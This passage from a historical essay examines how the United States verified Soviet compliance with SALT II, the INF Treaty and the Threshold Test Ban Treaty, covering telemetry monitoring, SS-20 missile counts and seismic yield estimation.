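Brown also argued that a one-year gap would do little harm, because a new or modified Soviet ICBM needed about 20 test flights over several years. The United States might miss some flights and lose some data from others, but it would judge the missile on the whole series. On television the next day, he said the United States could verify the treaty from the moment it took effect.

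An example with invented numbers shows why this was a serious argument. Suppose each flight independently has a one-in-four chance of giving American intelligence good data. The chance that at least one of 20 flights does so is then 99.7 percent (one minus 0.75 to the twentieth power). If the flights are spread evenly over five years and the United States learns nothing in the first year, 16 flights remain, and the chance is still 99 percent.

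Observing repeated flights also makes estimates more accurate. If analysts can estimate a missile's weight from one flight only to within 10 percent, they can't tell whether it has changed by 6 percent. But if the errors are random, averaging estimates from 16 flights cuts the typical error to 2.5 percent.

This only works if the gaps in monitoring differ from flight to flight. If the mountains hide the first part of every flight, the twentieth test reveals no more about that part than the first did. Encryption causes the same problem, because the Soviets could scramble the same measurements each time. The treaty barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it didn't list the measurements that had to stay readable. Graybeal thought this vagueness was wise, because a list would have told the Soviets which signals the United States could intercept and needed.

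The administration tried to show that it could monitor Soviet missile tests without the stations in Iran. It released secret data showing that on 19 April the United States had tracked a large SS-18 missile from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula, according to The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979). This was good evidence that the United States would notice a Soviet test, but weaker evidence that it could verify the 5 percent rule, since analysts can follow a missile across Asia without learning its launch weight.

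In July, Brown told senators it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets could develop, test and deploy a new ICBM without American monitors noticing, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). Few critics had claimed that the Soviets could hide an entire missile program. It was harder to detect whether the weight of a missile already in view had grown by slightly more than the treaty allowed.

### Glenn's conditions and Garn's refusal

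John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, had spent hundreds of hours studying verification, and many colleagues looked to him for guidance. He wanted to vote for the treaty but did not think the administration had made up for the loss of the Iranian stations. He complained that Brown minimized the importance of telemetry, while the analysts said it was "key".

The White House took Glenn's doubts seriously and tried to keep them out of a speech. In April, he planned to discuss the lost stations at a submarine christening and suggest ways to put monitoring on a more equal footing. Newsweek reported that Carter telephoned him, they talked for half an hour, and Glenn then dropped the passages. Rosalynn Carter, who also spoke at the ceremony, assured the audience that any treaty her husband signed would be verifiable.

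By July, Glenn was considering three reservations to the treaty. The first would urge the Soviets not to encrypt telemetry, and the second would require the administration to tell Congress when it complained to the Soviets about possible cheating. The third would require Moscow to announce all its ICBM tests in advance. This addressed the actual problem, which was how much data each flight would yield. The Pentagon could get its satellites, planes and ships into position before a test, which might make up for a good part of what it had lost in Iran. State Department aides thought the Soviets would very likely refuse.

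Jake Garn, a Utah Republican on the Intelligence Committee, used the later date. In a speech that spring, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, he said the United States could not replace the stations before 1984, a year before the treaty was due to expire. He called the administration's claim to have substitutes "a lie". He argued that the U-2 could not carry a large enough antenna and that planes would have to be in the air whenever the Soviets chose to launch.

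Garn may have believed that verifying the treaty required full restoration, or he may have understood Brown's distinction but rejected his estimate. He said that even an adequate replacement would take years. He had seen the secret briefings on the proposed substitutes and said he could not prove his point without breaching security. The administration also complained that secrecy kept it from making its case. One aide told Newsweek that there were answers to all the critics' charges, but that they were "three categories above top secret".

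New listening posts would probably not have won Garn's vote. He also objected to the number of heavy missiles the treaty let the Soviets keep and to its limits on American cruise missiles. He said the treaty had enough flawed provisions to deserve defeat, but he promised to help restore the lost capability.

### The Intelligence Committee's findings

In October 1979, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published mostly favorable confidence grades, with only a few provisions rated low. But it found that limits on the weapons' characteristics, which the Iranian stations had helped to monitor, were far harder to monitor than limits on their numbers. In the public version, the committee did not identify the low-rated provisions or mention Iran, but it described some components of the American monitoring system as "fragile" and called for more backup.

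The committee said in a footnote that the grades did not indicate military significance, which sensibly separated the monitor's job from the strategist's. But this left the public unable to tell whether a low grade concerned a technicality or one of the treaty's main protections.

Supporters could accurately quote the grades for the numerical limits and the committee's overall conclusion that SALT II "enhances the ability of the United States to monitor" the forces it limited. Opponents could just as accurately quote the low grades, or the prediction that the Soviets would exploit the treaty's ambiguities as far as they could. They could add that several legal changes in Soviet practice could together make it much harder to monitor weapons' characteristics.

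These statements are consistent because the committee was making two comparisons. It judged that monitoring would be better with the treaty than without it, since without one the Soviets could conceal whatever they liked. It also judged that monitoring would fall short of what some provisions required. A senator deciding how to vote needed both judgments and a view of which provisions mattered. The committee's members included Garn as well as Joseph Biden, who had decided by July that the treaty was verifiable, so it's not surprising that its public text was compatible with both men's views.

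The senators who read the classified evidence did not agree either. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported in July that the committee had a secret 14-volume study, which one observer thought "could be taken either way". Biden, Glenn and Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican vice chairman, all read it. Biden thought the treaty verifiable. Goldwater changed his mind in the treaty's favor on verification but still planned to vote no. Glenn had not reached a conclusion.

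### What the SALT I record showed

Both sides also had seven years of experience with the SALT I agreements of 1972. The committee noted that American analysts had wrongly feared a "missile gap" around 1960 and had later underestimated how fast the Soviets were deploying some weapons. It thought estimates of Soviet forces had improved since 1970 because of better sensors and analysis.

The best-known failure concerned the SS-19, a large missile that the Soviets fitted into slightly enlarged silos. In 1972 the Soviets had refused to define a "heavy" missile by its volume, and the Americans stated unilaterally that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The biggest light missile had a volume of about 69 cubic meters and the SS-19 about 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 study of alleged violations. The two countries had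 agreed to limit increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 percent, and American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had exceeded this. But a silo made 15 percent longer and 15 percent wider has about 52 percent more volume.

The Intelligence Committee called the SS-19 an intelligence surprise, but Graybeal, who had worked on SALT I, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the silo limit was meant to keep out an even larger missile, the SS-9, and that no one should have dreamed it would stop the SS-19. The Americans had known that new and probably larger missiles were coming. If he was right, the surprise was greater for Congress, which had heard Henry Kissinger present the silo limit as a safeguard in 1972.

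The SS-19 case is also a rough check on Brown's timetable. The Soviets began testing the missile in April 1973, and the United States did not complain to them about it until early 1975, almost two years later, even though the stations in Iran were working throughout. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that analysts needed time to determine the missile's volume with any precision, and Graybeal added that officials had argued over how to approach the issue. Censors removed part of McCrory's answer from the transcript, so the public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from measurement and how much from argument.

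In SALT I, the United States had let the Soviets have more missile submarines, partly because Soviet submarines had to travel farther to reach their targets. That disadvantage shrank when a new Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-8, turned out to have a longer range than the Americans had expected.

Counting was usually easier, but analysts made mistakes there too. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to declare six submarine launchers above the level at which the Soviets had to start scrapping older weapons. The Soviets declared 23. McCrory said that American intelligence then confirmed the Soviet figure, and that there was no violation because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers. An undercount of 17 is not reassuring, but the Soviets revealed it themselves, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were cheating.

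### The charge of suppression

Garn accused several administrations of deliberately hiding Soviet violations from the public to sell SALT II. The violations he listed included the SS-19 missile, 41 old ICBM launchers that the Soviets failed to dismantle on time in 1976, and about 150 extra silos at their missile fields. He also accused them of testing an air defense system, the SA-5, for use against ballistic missiles, which would have breached the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

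Officials accepted many of these facts but disputed their significance. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September that he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves. The SS-19 had contradicted only the American statement, which did not bind the Soviets. The late dismantling was the only clear violation of agreed procedures that he knew of. The Soviets had admitted it before the Americans could raise it, and had later caught up.

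The State Department said the United States had closed the matter of the extra silos in 1977, after concluding that the Soviets were using them as launch control centers. The Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviets would try to install 150 illegal missiles, knowing that the United States would notice, but worried that they might convert the silos later. Graybeal considered the SA-5 case among the most delicate and potentially damaging. The Soviets stopped that activity after the United States complained.

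Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor in the compliance talks, wrote that whenever the United States had questioned a Soviet practice, either the Soviets had stopped or new information had settled the concern. He added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

American intelligence had seen something in all these disputed cases, so the cases are better evidence of how the government interpreted and responded to Soviet behavior than of its chance of detecting a well-hidden violation. Garn himself pointed out that the United States would not find the successful deceptions.

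The Intelligence Committee confirmed part of his charge, finding that intelligence about possible Soviet violations was withheld, in some cases and for a time, from executive branch officials who needed it. Congress did not receive the monitoring intelligence either, because it then had no intelligence oversight committee. This was a serious failure, since officials cannot protect a treaty by acting on reports they never see. But the committee did not say who had withheld the information or why, and it did not endorse the claim of a continuing campaign to deceive the public. The heads of the main intelligence agencies told the committee that they understood their duty to keep it fully informed about SALT II.

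Secrecy made Garn's charge hard to answer. The compliance talks were private, and Graybeal and Buchheim both thought this had made the talks more candid. Senator Edmund Muskie told the two men that the public was "more inclined to believe a specific charge that is not specifically answered" than a general defense. The Foreign Relations Committee asked the administration to declassify the hearing and published an edited version that November.

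### From verification to defense spending

In late July, Marsh reported a growing belief in the Senate that the treaty was adequately verifiable. Malcolm Toon, the outgoing ambassador to Moscow, had overcome his own doubts about verification and endorsed the treaty. Marsh also reported that the debate was shifting toward demands for more military spending. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation in return for his support.

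The change was not complete. An issue of Time with the same date as Marsh's article quoted Biden predicting that verification would be "the cutting issue" both in committee and on the Senate floor. In September, news broke of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, which American intelligence had taken a long time to identify. The brigade had nothing to do with missile telemetry, but Meyer wrote that it had raised new doubts among senators about monitoring SALT. He expected Turkey's refusal of the planes to add to those doubts, and thought Glenn and Toon would now be harder to persuade.

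The administration was also trying to counter a letter of concern signed by 19 senators when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chance of a vote, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documentary record of SALT II.

The Senate never voted on the treaty, so it's hard to know how much the estimates mattered. Goldwater accepted the favorable estimate and opposed the treaty anyway. Nunn's stated condition for supporting it was a larger defense budget, which had little to do with whether monitoring would recover in one year or five. But Glenn had said in April that he would not vote for the treaty unless he was sure the United States could monitor Soviet tests adequately. The Press reported that a number of undecided senators were likely to follow his lead, but the invasion ended the debate before it became clear how many would.

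## The INF Treaty: how many missiles could be hidden

In 1988 the Senate took up the INF Treaty, which was much easier to monitor than SALT II. It let American inspectors visit Soviet missile bases and stationed some at the gates of a Soviet missile factory. It also banned a class of missiles instead of capping their number, so one forbidden missile found after the deadline would prove a violation. But senators could not learn from either the inspections or the ban how many of these missiles the Soviets had to begin with.

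The argument centered on the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that threatened American allies in Europe and Asia. The Soviets said they had 650. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought the Soviets might have as many as 1,200.

### Why missiles in storage mattered

Missile silos don't move, so satellites can photograph them repeatedly. The SS-20 traveled in a canister on a vehicle, and an opinion article hostile to the treaty, clipped for the CIA's file on it, pointed out that the Soviets could hide such a missile under any roof. American intelligence could usually count the missiles deployed at known bases, but had much more trouble counting "non-deployed" missiles, which were kept in storage.

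Under the SALT agreements, the two sides mostly counted launchers, so a spare missile in a warehouse did not affect the totals. The INF Treaty required the Soviets to destroy every SS-20, including spares, so the United States had to know how many spares there were.

The Americans had little direct knowledge of the SS-20. Just before the signing, a Soviet general told them that Moscow would not supply a photograph of the missile because they would never see it outside its canister. The Americans insisted, and the Soviets transmitted a picture on the morning of the ceremony.

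The treaty's inspections started from a list of 128 sites that the Soviets declared. Inspectors could count the missiles there, watch the Soviets remove them and return at short notice. In November 1987 the Reagan administration briefly proposed allowing inspections beyond the declared sites, which officials called the "Froot Loops plan". If the Soviets asked to see an innocent private plant, such as one making breakfast cereal, the United States would consult the owner and let them in. Each country would also keep a secret list of places that were off limits. The American negotiators had doubts about this, and their Soviet counterpart dismissed it immediately. The final treaty confined short-notice inspections to the declared sites.

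Inspectors could therefore confirm every entry on the Soviet list and still never come near a missile that the Soviets had left off it.

### Counting missiles from launchers

American analysts began with the missiles they could associate with launchers at known bases, which the administration put at 441. They then added reloads, because the Soviets had designed the SS-20's launcher to fire more than once and the Pentagon's public reports on Soviet forces had long credited each launcher with at least one spare missile. That assumption doubled the count to 882. The DIA thought the Soviets also had 200 to 300 missiles in store for test firings and to replace damaged ones, which brought its total to between 1,000 and 1,200.

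Analysts can also work out how many missiles the Soviets should have had by starting with an estimate of the number built and subtracting those fired or scrapped. The CIA prepared a file called *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) for its director, William Webster, to use at a Senate hearing. When the agency released the file in 2012, it withheld three pages near the front, which probably contained the estimate itself.

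Most of the public figures come from the New York City Tribune, which covered the dispute closely in January and February 1988. The last column in this table shows each figure divided by 441, the number of deployed missiles.

| Source of the figure | SS-20s | Compared with the Soviet declaration | Missiles per deployed launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 50–100 fewer | 1.2–1.4 |
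| Soviet declaration | 650 | – | 1.5 |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | about 700 | 50 more | 1.6 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, 1988 | 950 | 300 more | 2.2 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 more | 2.3–2.7 |
| Highest figure in circulation | 2,250 | 1,600 more | 5.1 |

The agencies' estimates differed largely over how many reloads the Soviets had built. The Soviet declaration was right if they had built about one reload for every two launchers, but at least 230 missiles short if they had built one for each launcher. The figure of 2,250 rested on indications that the Soviets planned to have five missiles per launcher, which is weak evidence of how many missiles their factories delivered.

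The CIA's estimate is close to the Soviet figure, but it can't serve as an independent check because analysts revised it in response to the Soviet declaration. According to the Tribune, the CIA and the State Department had been considerably embarrassed when the Soviets declared more missiles than the two had estimated, and they then raised their own number to about 700. Their earlier, independent estimate was at least 50 missiles too low.

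That error is slight evidence of Soviet honesty. If the Soviets had known the CIA's estimate, they could have declared 600 missiles and hidden 50 without contradicting it.

The draft National Intelligence Estimate gave a figure of 950, a compromise that more than half of the analysts in the working group could accept. It is exactly halfway between 700 and 1,200, which may be a coincidence. The analysts disagreed about one assumption, so the true number was probably close to one side's figure or the other's, and 950 would be wrong by hundreds in either case. A midpoint is a more reasonable guess when errors are random.

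### Helms and the missing missiles

Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, subtracted the Soviet figure from the higher estimates and charged that the Soviets were already hiding the difference, which news reports put at between 165 and 300 missiles. A hidden force of 300 would have carried 900 warheads, compared with the 1,667 Soviet warheads that the committee's staff estimated the treaty would remove from front-line service.

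His subtraction treated the higher estimate as a count, but analysts had inferred it largely from the reload assumption. If that assumption was wrong, some of the supposedly hidden missiles might never have been built. Helms's memorandum to his colleagues conceded that the highest figure was derived, though he thought the assumptions behind it were reasonable.

He had a stronger case when he asked, on 28 January, why the DIA stuck by its estimates while the CIA and the State Department stuck by the Soviet declaration. He suggested that someone had "cooked" the books. According to Belcher, Paul Nitze replied that the Soviet data were, on the whole, "within the bounds of our intelligence estimates". Nitze's reply was accurate but not very informative, since the agencies' estimates ranged from 550 to 1,200.

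Helms had also tried to use a secret document. On 25 January, the first day of the hearings, he had an aide carry a paper stamped "Top Secret" to Secretary of State George Shultz, who refused to open it in front of the television cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reports that Helms then said Webster had written to him calling the allegations "substantially accurate". Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, apparently quoting the same letter, said Webster had added that they were not "a sufficient basis to draw conclusions" about Soviet behavior. The committee arranged to question Webster in private that Friday.

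The Tribune believed the paper dealt partly with two Soviet bases that were being converted from the SS-20 to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. American intelligence had reported that 36 SS-20s had disappeared from these bases. Some suspected that the Soviets had moved SS-20s into the SS-25 garages, which were about ten feet longer. The obvious innocent explanation was that the Soviets were replacing an old missile with a new one. The treaty still addressed the suspicion. During its first three years, the United States could require the Soviets to expose all the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base to American satellites, up to six times a year.

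The newspaper also mentioned an intelligence assessment that gave the United States only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. This is the closest thing to a public detection probability in the whole debate, but it is hard to interpret because the article did not say what period it covered or how the Soviets were supposed to be hiding the missile. If the 20 percent applied independently to each missile, the chance of finding at least one of ten would be about 89 percent. If all ten were in the same place, it might still be about 20 percent. The assessment also concerned a deployed missile, and one in a warehouse would presumably be harder to find.

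There were other reasons to doubt American capabilities. A 1986 report to the director of central intelligence had concluded that the intelligence agencies had limited ability to deal with mobile missiles. The space shuttle disaster that year had also delayed the launch of a satellite needed to look for them.

Helms kept raising the subject. In March he announced a closed session of the Foreign Relations Committee on hidden SS-20s, WTOP News (1988) reported. Webster's staff at the CIA had given him a point-by-point reply to a long letter Helms had written in 1985 about the agency's failings, in case Helms questioned its competence and objectivity.

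### The alleged pressure on the DIA's director

On 4 February the Tribune reported that senior officials had tried to make the DIA lower its estimate. It said Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the agency's director, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, to do so at a meeting in a secure Pentagon conference room, with Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also present. The National Security Archive's *General Leonard H. Perroots, Who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017) credits Perroots with helping to calm a nuclear scare in 1983.

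One unnamed official went further and said Perroots was "ordered" to reduce his estimate. According to this official, someone warned Perroots that sticking to his number could embarrass the administration and jeopardize the treaty. He reportedly refused, saying that no new intelligence cast doubt on the range of 1,000 to 1,200, and the meeting ended inconclusively.

This allegation is unconfirmed and fairly weak. It rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources. The article dates the meeting to a Thursday in one paragraph and a Friday in another, and it describes a request in some places and an order in others. None of the other articles released in the CIA's file repeats the story, and no public confirmation or denial by the three men seems to have surfaced. The reporter had also seen Helms's memorandum and knew what the senator's staff were saying privately, so the sources may have wanted the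 treaty to fail.

Several other newspapers reported that the DIA's estimate was higher than the CIA's, so the disagreement was real. As defense secretary, Carlucci had good reason to ask why his own agency's estimate differed from the CIA's by hundreds of missiles, and even to challenge the reload assumption. Telling an intelligence chief to change a number because it might lose votes would be a serious abuse. The article doesn't include enough of the conversation to show which happened, but it does report that the number did not change.

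### Would missiles the Soviets couldn't test still matter?

Even if the Soviet declaration was false, the administration could answer with Nitze's point that missiles the Soviets couldn't flight-test would grow unreliable. In his December 1987 speech, he said the United States would also detect any attempt to train troops to use hidden missiles or to maintain bases for them. The hidden missiles would therefore not be a militarily significant force, and the treaty would meet his definition of effective verification.

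Carlucci told senators hidden missiles would quickly lose their military effectiveness. Caspar Weinberger, his predecessor, said he did not know whether the Soviets had 200 extra missiles, but that any they hid would soon become unreliable.

None of them said publicly how soon, but it could have taken years. The Soviets had been deploying the SS-20 since the late 1970s and already knew how it performed. Without flight tests, they would have lost track of how the missiles were aging, but only gradually. The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, so the Soviets could legally collect new data on the SS-20 at the start.

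The SS-25 further weakened the argument. The Soviets had told the Americans that its first stage was very similar to the SS-20's. The Soviets could keep testing SS-25s, and some of what they learned might apply to hidden SS-20s. Crews who trained on the SS-25 would presumably also have learned some of the skills needed for the SS-20.

Declining reliability is a good answer to the fear that the Soviets would hide ten missiles, but it is much less reassuring if they hid 300, because even if half of those failed, the rest would still deliver 450 warheads. Richard Perle, the Pentagon's top arms control expert until 1987, and his former aide Frank Gaffney argued that the Soviets could hide enough SS-20s to hit every critical military target in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say*. They thought the Soviets could retire some missiles and hide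 them before inspectors arrived to monitor the destruction.

Nitze's argument is more convincing as a claim about Soviet confidence. He told senators that without flight tests the Soviets would question the missiles' effectiveness. A general planning a surprise attack would have to rely on weapons that nobody had fired for years, and bringing them out of hiding might give the attack away. Those risks should discourage most planners, but they would matter less if Moscow wanted the missiles only as a reserve for a war that had already begun.

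The administration's supporters also argued, with good reason, that the Soviets had little to gain by hiding missiles. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Halsted, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, noted that the SS-25 could hit any target the SS-20 could, and that the Soviets could build more SS-25s in the open because the Reagan administration had stopped observing SALT II's limits. Nitze agreed that long-range missiles could cover the same targets, though he thought using them that way was generally wasteful.

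Opponents used the same fact against the treaty. The hostile opinion article questioned the value of banning SS-20s when Moscow was building SS-25s that could strike the same places. The two arguments support each other, because the better the SS-25 was as a substitute, the less reason the Soviets had to cheat and the less military threat the treaty removed.

The arguments about reliability and motive might lead a senator to vote for the treaty without knowing how many missiles the Soviets had, which is a respectable position. But neither argument gives any reason to believe that the Soviets had only 650, the Soviet figure that Shultz had publicly accepted.

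### What the Intelligence Committee obtained

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began its staff review while the treaty was still being negotiated. By its own count, it spent 48 of its 206 meetings and hearings in 1987 and 1988 on the treaty. Defense Department witnesses told the committee what levels of cheating they considered militarily significant, which the Joint Chiefs refused to do for START four years later. Those levels remained secret, and the public report, the U.S. Senate's *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities* (1988), was only nine pages long.

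The committee used the review to bargain for more intelligence funding. The administration promised extra money for technical means that could monitor both the INF Treaty and possible future agreements such as START. Senators had leverage because the agencies had admitted they needed help. Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader, supported the treaty but said that intelligence would need more resources, and the agencies' chiefs had assured him that they could do the job with those resources. The new money would raise the chance of finding hidden missiles over the following years, but it could not help senators find out in the spring of 1988 whether there were any.

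The committee also helped to settle a dispute that the two governments had in the spring of 1988 over how inspections would work at Votkinsk, the factory near the Urals where 30 American inspectors would live for up to 13 years. The Soviets had assembled SS-20s there and were now assembling SS-25s, and a sealed canister leaving by truck might hold either missile. The treaty let inspectors use scales, measuring equipment and X-ray-type imaging at the exit, and look inside canisters eight times a year.

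Senators David Boren and William Cohen, who led the committee, left a closed meeting dissatisfied with the administration's assurances. They said they would urge the Senate's leaders to delay the debate until the two sides had resolved the matter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Members of the committee then met with officials and helped draft the American negotiating statement. The Soviets accepted that inspectors could examine SS-25s leaving Votkinsk, and the two governments clarified which types of missile the treaty banned. One senator told colleagues afterward, in the Congressional Record (1988), that the negotiators had gone back to do "the work that had been left undone".

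These improvements mainly made it harder to build new SS-20s in secret. Inspectors at the factory gate would never see a missile that had left the plant in 1985 and gone into an undeclared warehouse.

Halsted doubted that short-notice inspections would add much confidence either. If American intelligence suspected a violation and inspectors then found nothing, officials in Washington might be reassured or might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. This was less of a problem at Votkinsk, where inspectors were always present and did not need a suspicion to start looking.

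On 23 May, Helms proposed an amendment to postpone the treaty's entry into force until the President certified that the Soviet reports on SS-20s were accurate. The Senate set it aside by 81 votes to 13, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 1988). A president could hardly have honestly certified the reports while the DIA believed that the Soviets had hundreds more missiles than they had reported.

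Two days later Helms proposed letting either side leave the treaty if the other had supplied false data on its missiles. The Senate rejected this by 89 votes to 9 according to Voteview (1988), or by 89 to 10 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. None of the ten failed attempts to change the treaty's text won more than 26 votes, and Helms admitted he was "licked".

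The lopsided votes do not show that senators believed the Soviet number. No more than a dozen opposed the treaty to begin with, according to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*. Many of the others may have thought 300 hidden missiles were unlikely, or that the treaty was worth having even if they existed.

### The 654 SS-20s

The Soviets destroyed their last declared SS-20 at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, and the American team's leader signed the inspection report alongside a Soviet colonel. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) gives the total as 654, four more than the figure reported in 1988. The Soviets corrected some errors in their data that summer, which may account for the difference.

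The match with the declaration is weaker evidence than it appears, because inspectors counted the missiles that the Soviets presented for destruction. If the Soviets had hidden another 300, the inspectors would still have counted 654.

The launcher count is more informative. The Soviets destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers, according to Hafemeister, or one for every 1.3 missiles. If each launcher had one reload, as the Pentagon assumed, the Soviets should have had at least 1,018 missiles. Either that assumption was badly wrong, or the Soviets kept more than 360 missiles.

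The assumption was probably wrong. The 1993 compliance report, which focused on violations, mentioned no hidden SS-20 force. Its complaint about the location of SS-20s was that the Soviets had briefly parked some outside two elimination sites. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and keeping hundreds of missiles secret would have required many guards and technicians to stay silent. This isn't proof, but the DIA's estimate now looks much too high and the CIA's about right, though the CIA reached its estimate partly by adjusting to the Soviet figure.

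### The 72 SS-23s

The Soviets left 72 SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe off their list, and these came to light in 1990. The Soviets had destroyed 239 declared SS-23s under the treaty, so the list had omitted nearly a quarter of the known total.

The discovery of shorter-range missiles in allied countries shows that American intelligence could overlook dozens of banned missiles for more than two years after the signing. It is not direct evidence for Helms's accusation that the Soviets were hiding SS-20s inside the Soviet Union, and it does not strengthen the DIA's reload assumption.

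It is also a problem for Nitze's argument. Allied states had these missiles and must have stored and maintained them, and presumably trained crews for them. Nitze had expected the United States to detect that kind of activity. Perhaps American analysts saw some of it and mistook it for ordinary work with permitted missiles, or perhaps they weren't looking for it in those countries. Either way, signs of activity are useful only if analysts recognize them.

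### The 9M729

The best evidence in Nitze's favor came a quarter of a century later. In 2014 the State Department publicly charged Russia with violating the treaty, and it repeated the finding every year through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The weapon was a new ground-launched cruise missile, and the United States released its Russian designation, 9M729, late in 2017. There was little sign, according to the same report, that Russia ever accepted that the missile could fly to the forbidden ranges.

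The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after only 13 years, so the United States made this discovery without them. A country has to test a new missile before relying on it, and foreign intelligence can observe the tests. Nitze's reasoning holds up well on that point. But Helms was worried about finished missiles that the Soviets had already tested, so catching Russia's new 9M729 is very weak evidence of how likely the United States was to find an old SS-20 in a warehouse.

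After the United States detected the violation, however, Russia went on to deploy several battalions with the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). In October 2018, four years after the public charge, Defense Secretary James Mattis was still warning that if Russia did not change course, the United States would have to match its capabilities. Russia kept the benefit that Nitze's standard was meant to deny it, even though the United States had years of warning.

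## The Threshold Test Ban: how seismic readings were converted into explosive yields

The two sides in the dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty disagreed about how large each Soviet test had been. Hardly anyone doubted that the United States would notice a 150-kiloton test, because an underground explosion that large shakes seismometers around the world, whereas an SS-20 in a warehouse gives off no signal. For much of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviets of "likely" violations, and the charge depended mainly on one number in a formula that few senators could check.

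### How the limit became 150 kilotons

A participant in the 1974 talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the yield limit to the two leaders. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), a history very critical of the Reagan and Bush administrations, that Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 at the defense secretary's insistence before the Soviets could respond.

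American experts thought they could monitor any of the three limits from outside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the United States most likely chose 150 kilotons because it interfered least with American weapons programs. The treaty excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers can't predict a new weapon's yield exactly.

### From magnitude to yield

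The treaty limits the energy of an explosion, but a distant seismometer records only how much the ground moves. Seismologists usually measure P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. They correct the size of the waves for distance, take the logarithm and average the results from many stations. This gives the magnitude, which they convert to a yield with a formula of this form:

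magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant b describes how fast the magnitude rises with yield, and a depends on the rock at the test site. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, is colder and transmits the waves well. The same bomb produces a larger magnitude there, so an analyst who uses the Nevada formula for a Semipalatinsk test will overestimate its yield.

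As an illustration, suppose b is 0.8 and the Soviet site adds 0.2 to every magnitude. An analyst who doesn't correct for this overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.8), or about 1.8, so a legal 150-kiloton test appears to be about 267 kilotons.

The United States had seen a larger error in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

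The government kept its own constants secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gave a formula for large Nevada explosions equivalent to a = 3.96 and b = 0.8. Evernden and Marsh wrote that the government had subtracted only 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes since 1977, and that the right correction for Semipalatinsk was 0.45. The largest Soviet tests there had magnitudes of about 6.2.

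| Correction subtracted | Yield estimated from magnitude 6.2 | Yield estimated for a true 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 550 |
| 0.2 | 355 | 310 |
| 0.35 | 230 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 175 | 150 |

*Kilotons, calculated from Evernden and Marsh's formula. The last column assumes that the true difference between the sites is 0.45.*

Negotiators could have avoided the conversion by limiting the magnitude itself. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, a 1960 American draft treaty would have banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75. But if the difference between the sites is 0.45 magnitude units, a common magnitude limit would let the United States test bombs in Nevada that were more than three and a half times as powerful as those the Soviets could test at Semipalatinsk.

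### The 1977 correction

The two countries began observing the limit in April 1976, and the Air Force's monitoring center soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the magnitudes of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

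The government used the same low correction to watch for violations and to make accusations. A low correction is sensible for an agency whose worst mistake would be to miss a violation, but it is a bad basis for an accusation because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal.

Seismologists could check the correction with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two sets of yields agree for Semipalatinsk, while 0.2 left a clear mismatch. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times, also gave 0.45, though another gave 0.35.

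Some experts had objected that explosions can release stress stored in the rock and distort the surface waves. Evernden and Marsh replied that seismologists now generally accepted there was no evidence of this in the large Soviet tests. Evernden was defending his own work, as he had been arguing for a larger correction since the 1970s, but the agreement between two different methods strongly supports the larger correction.

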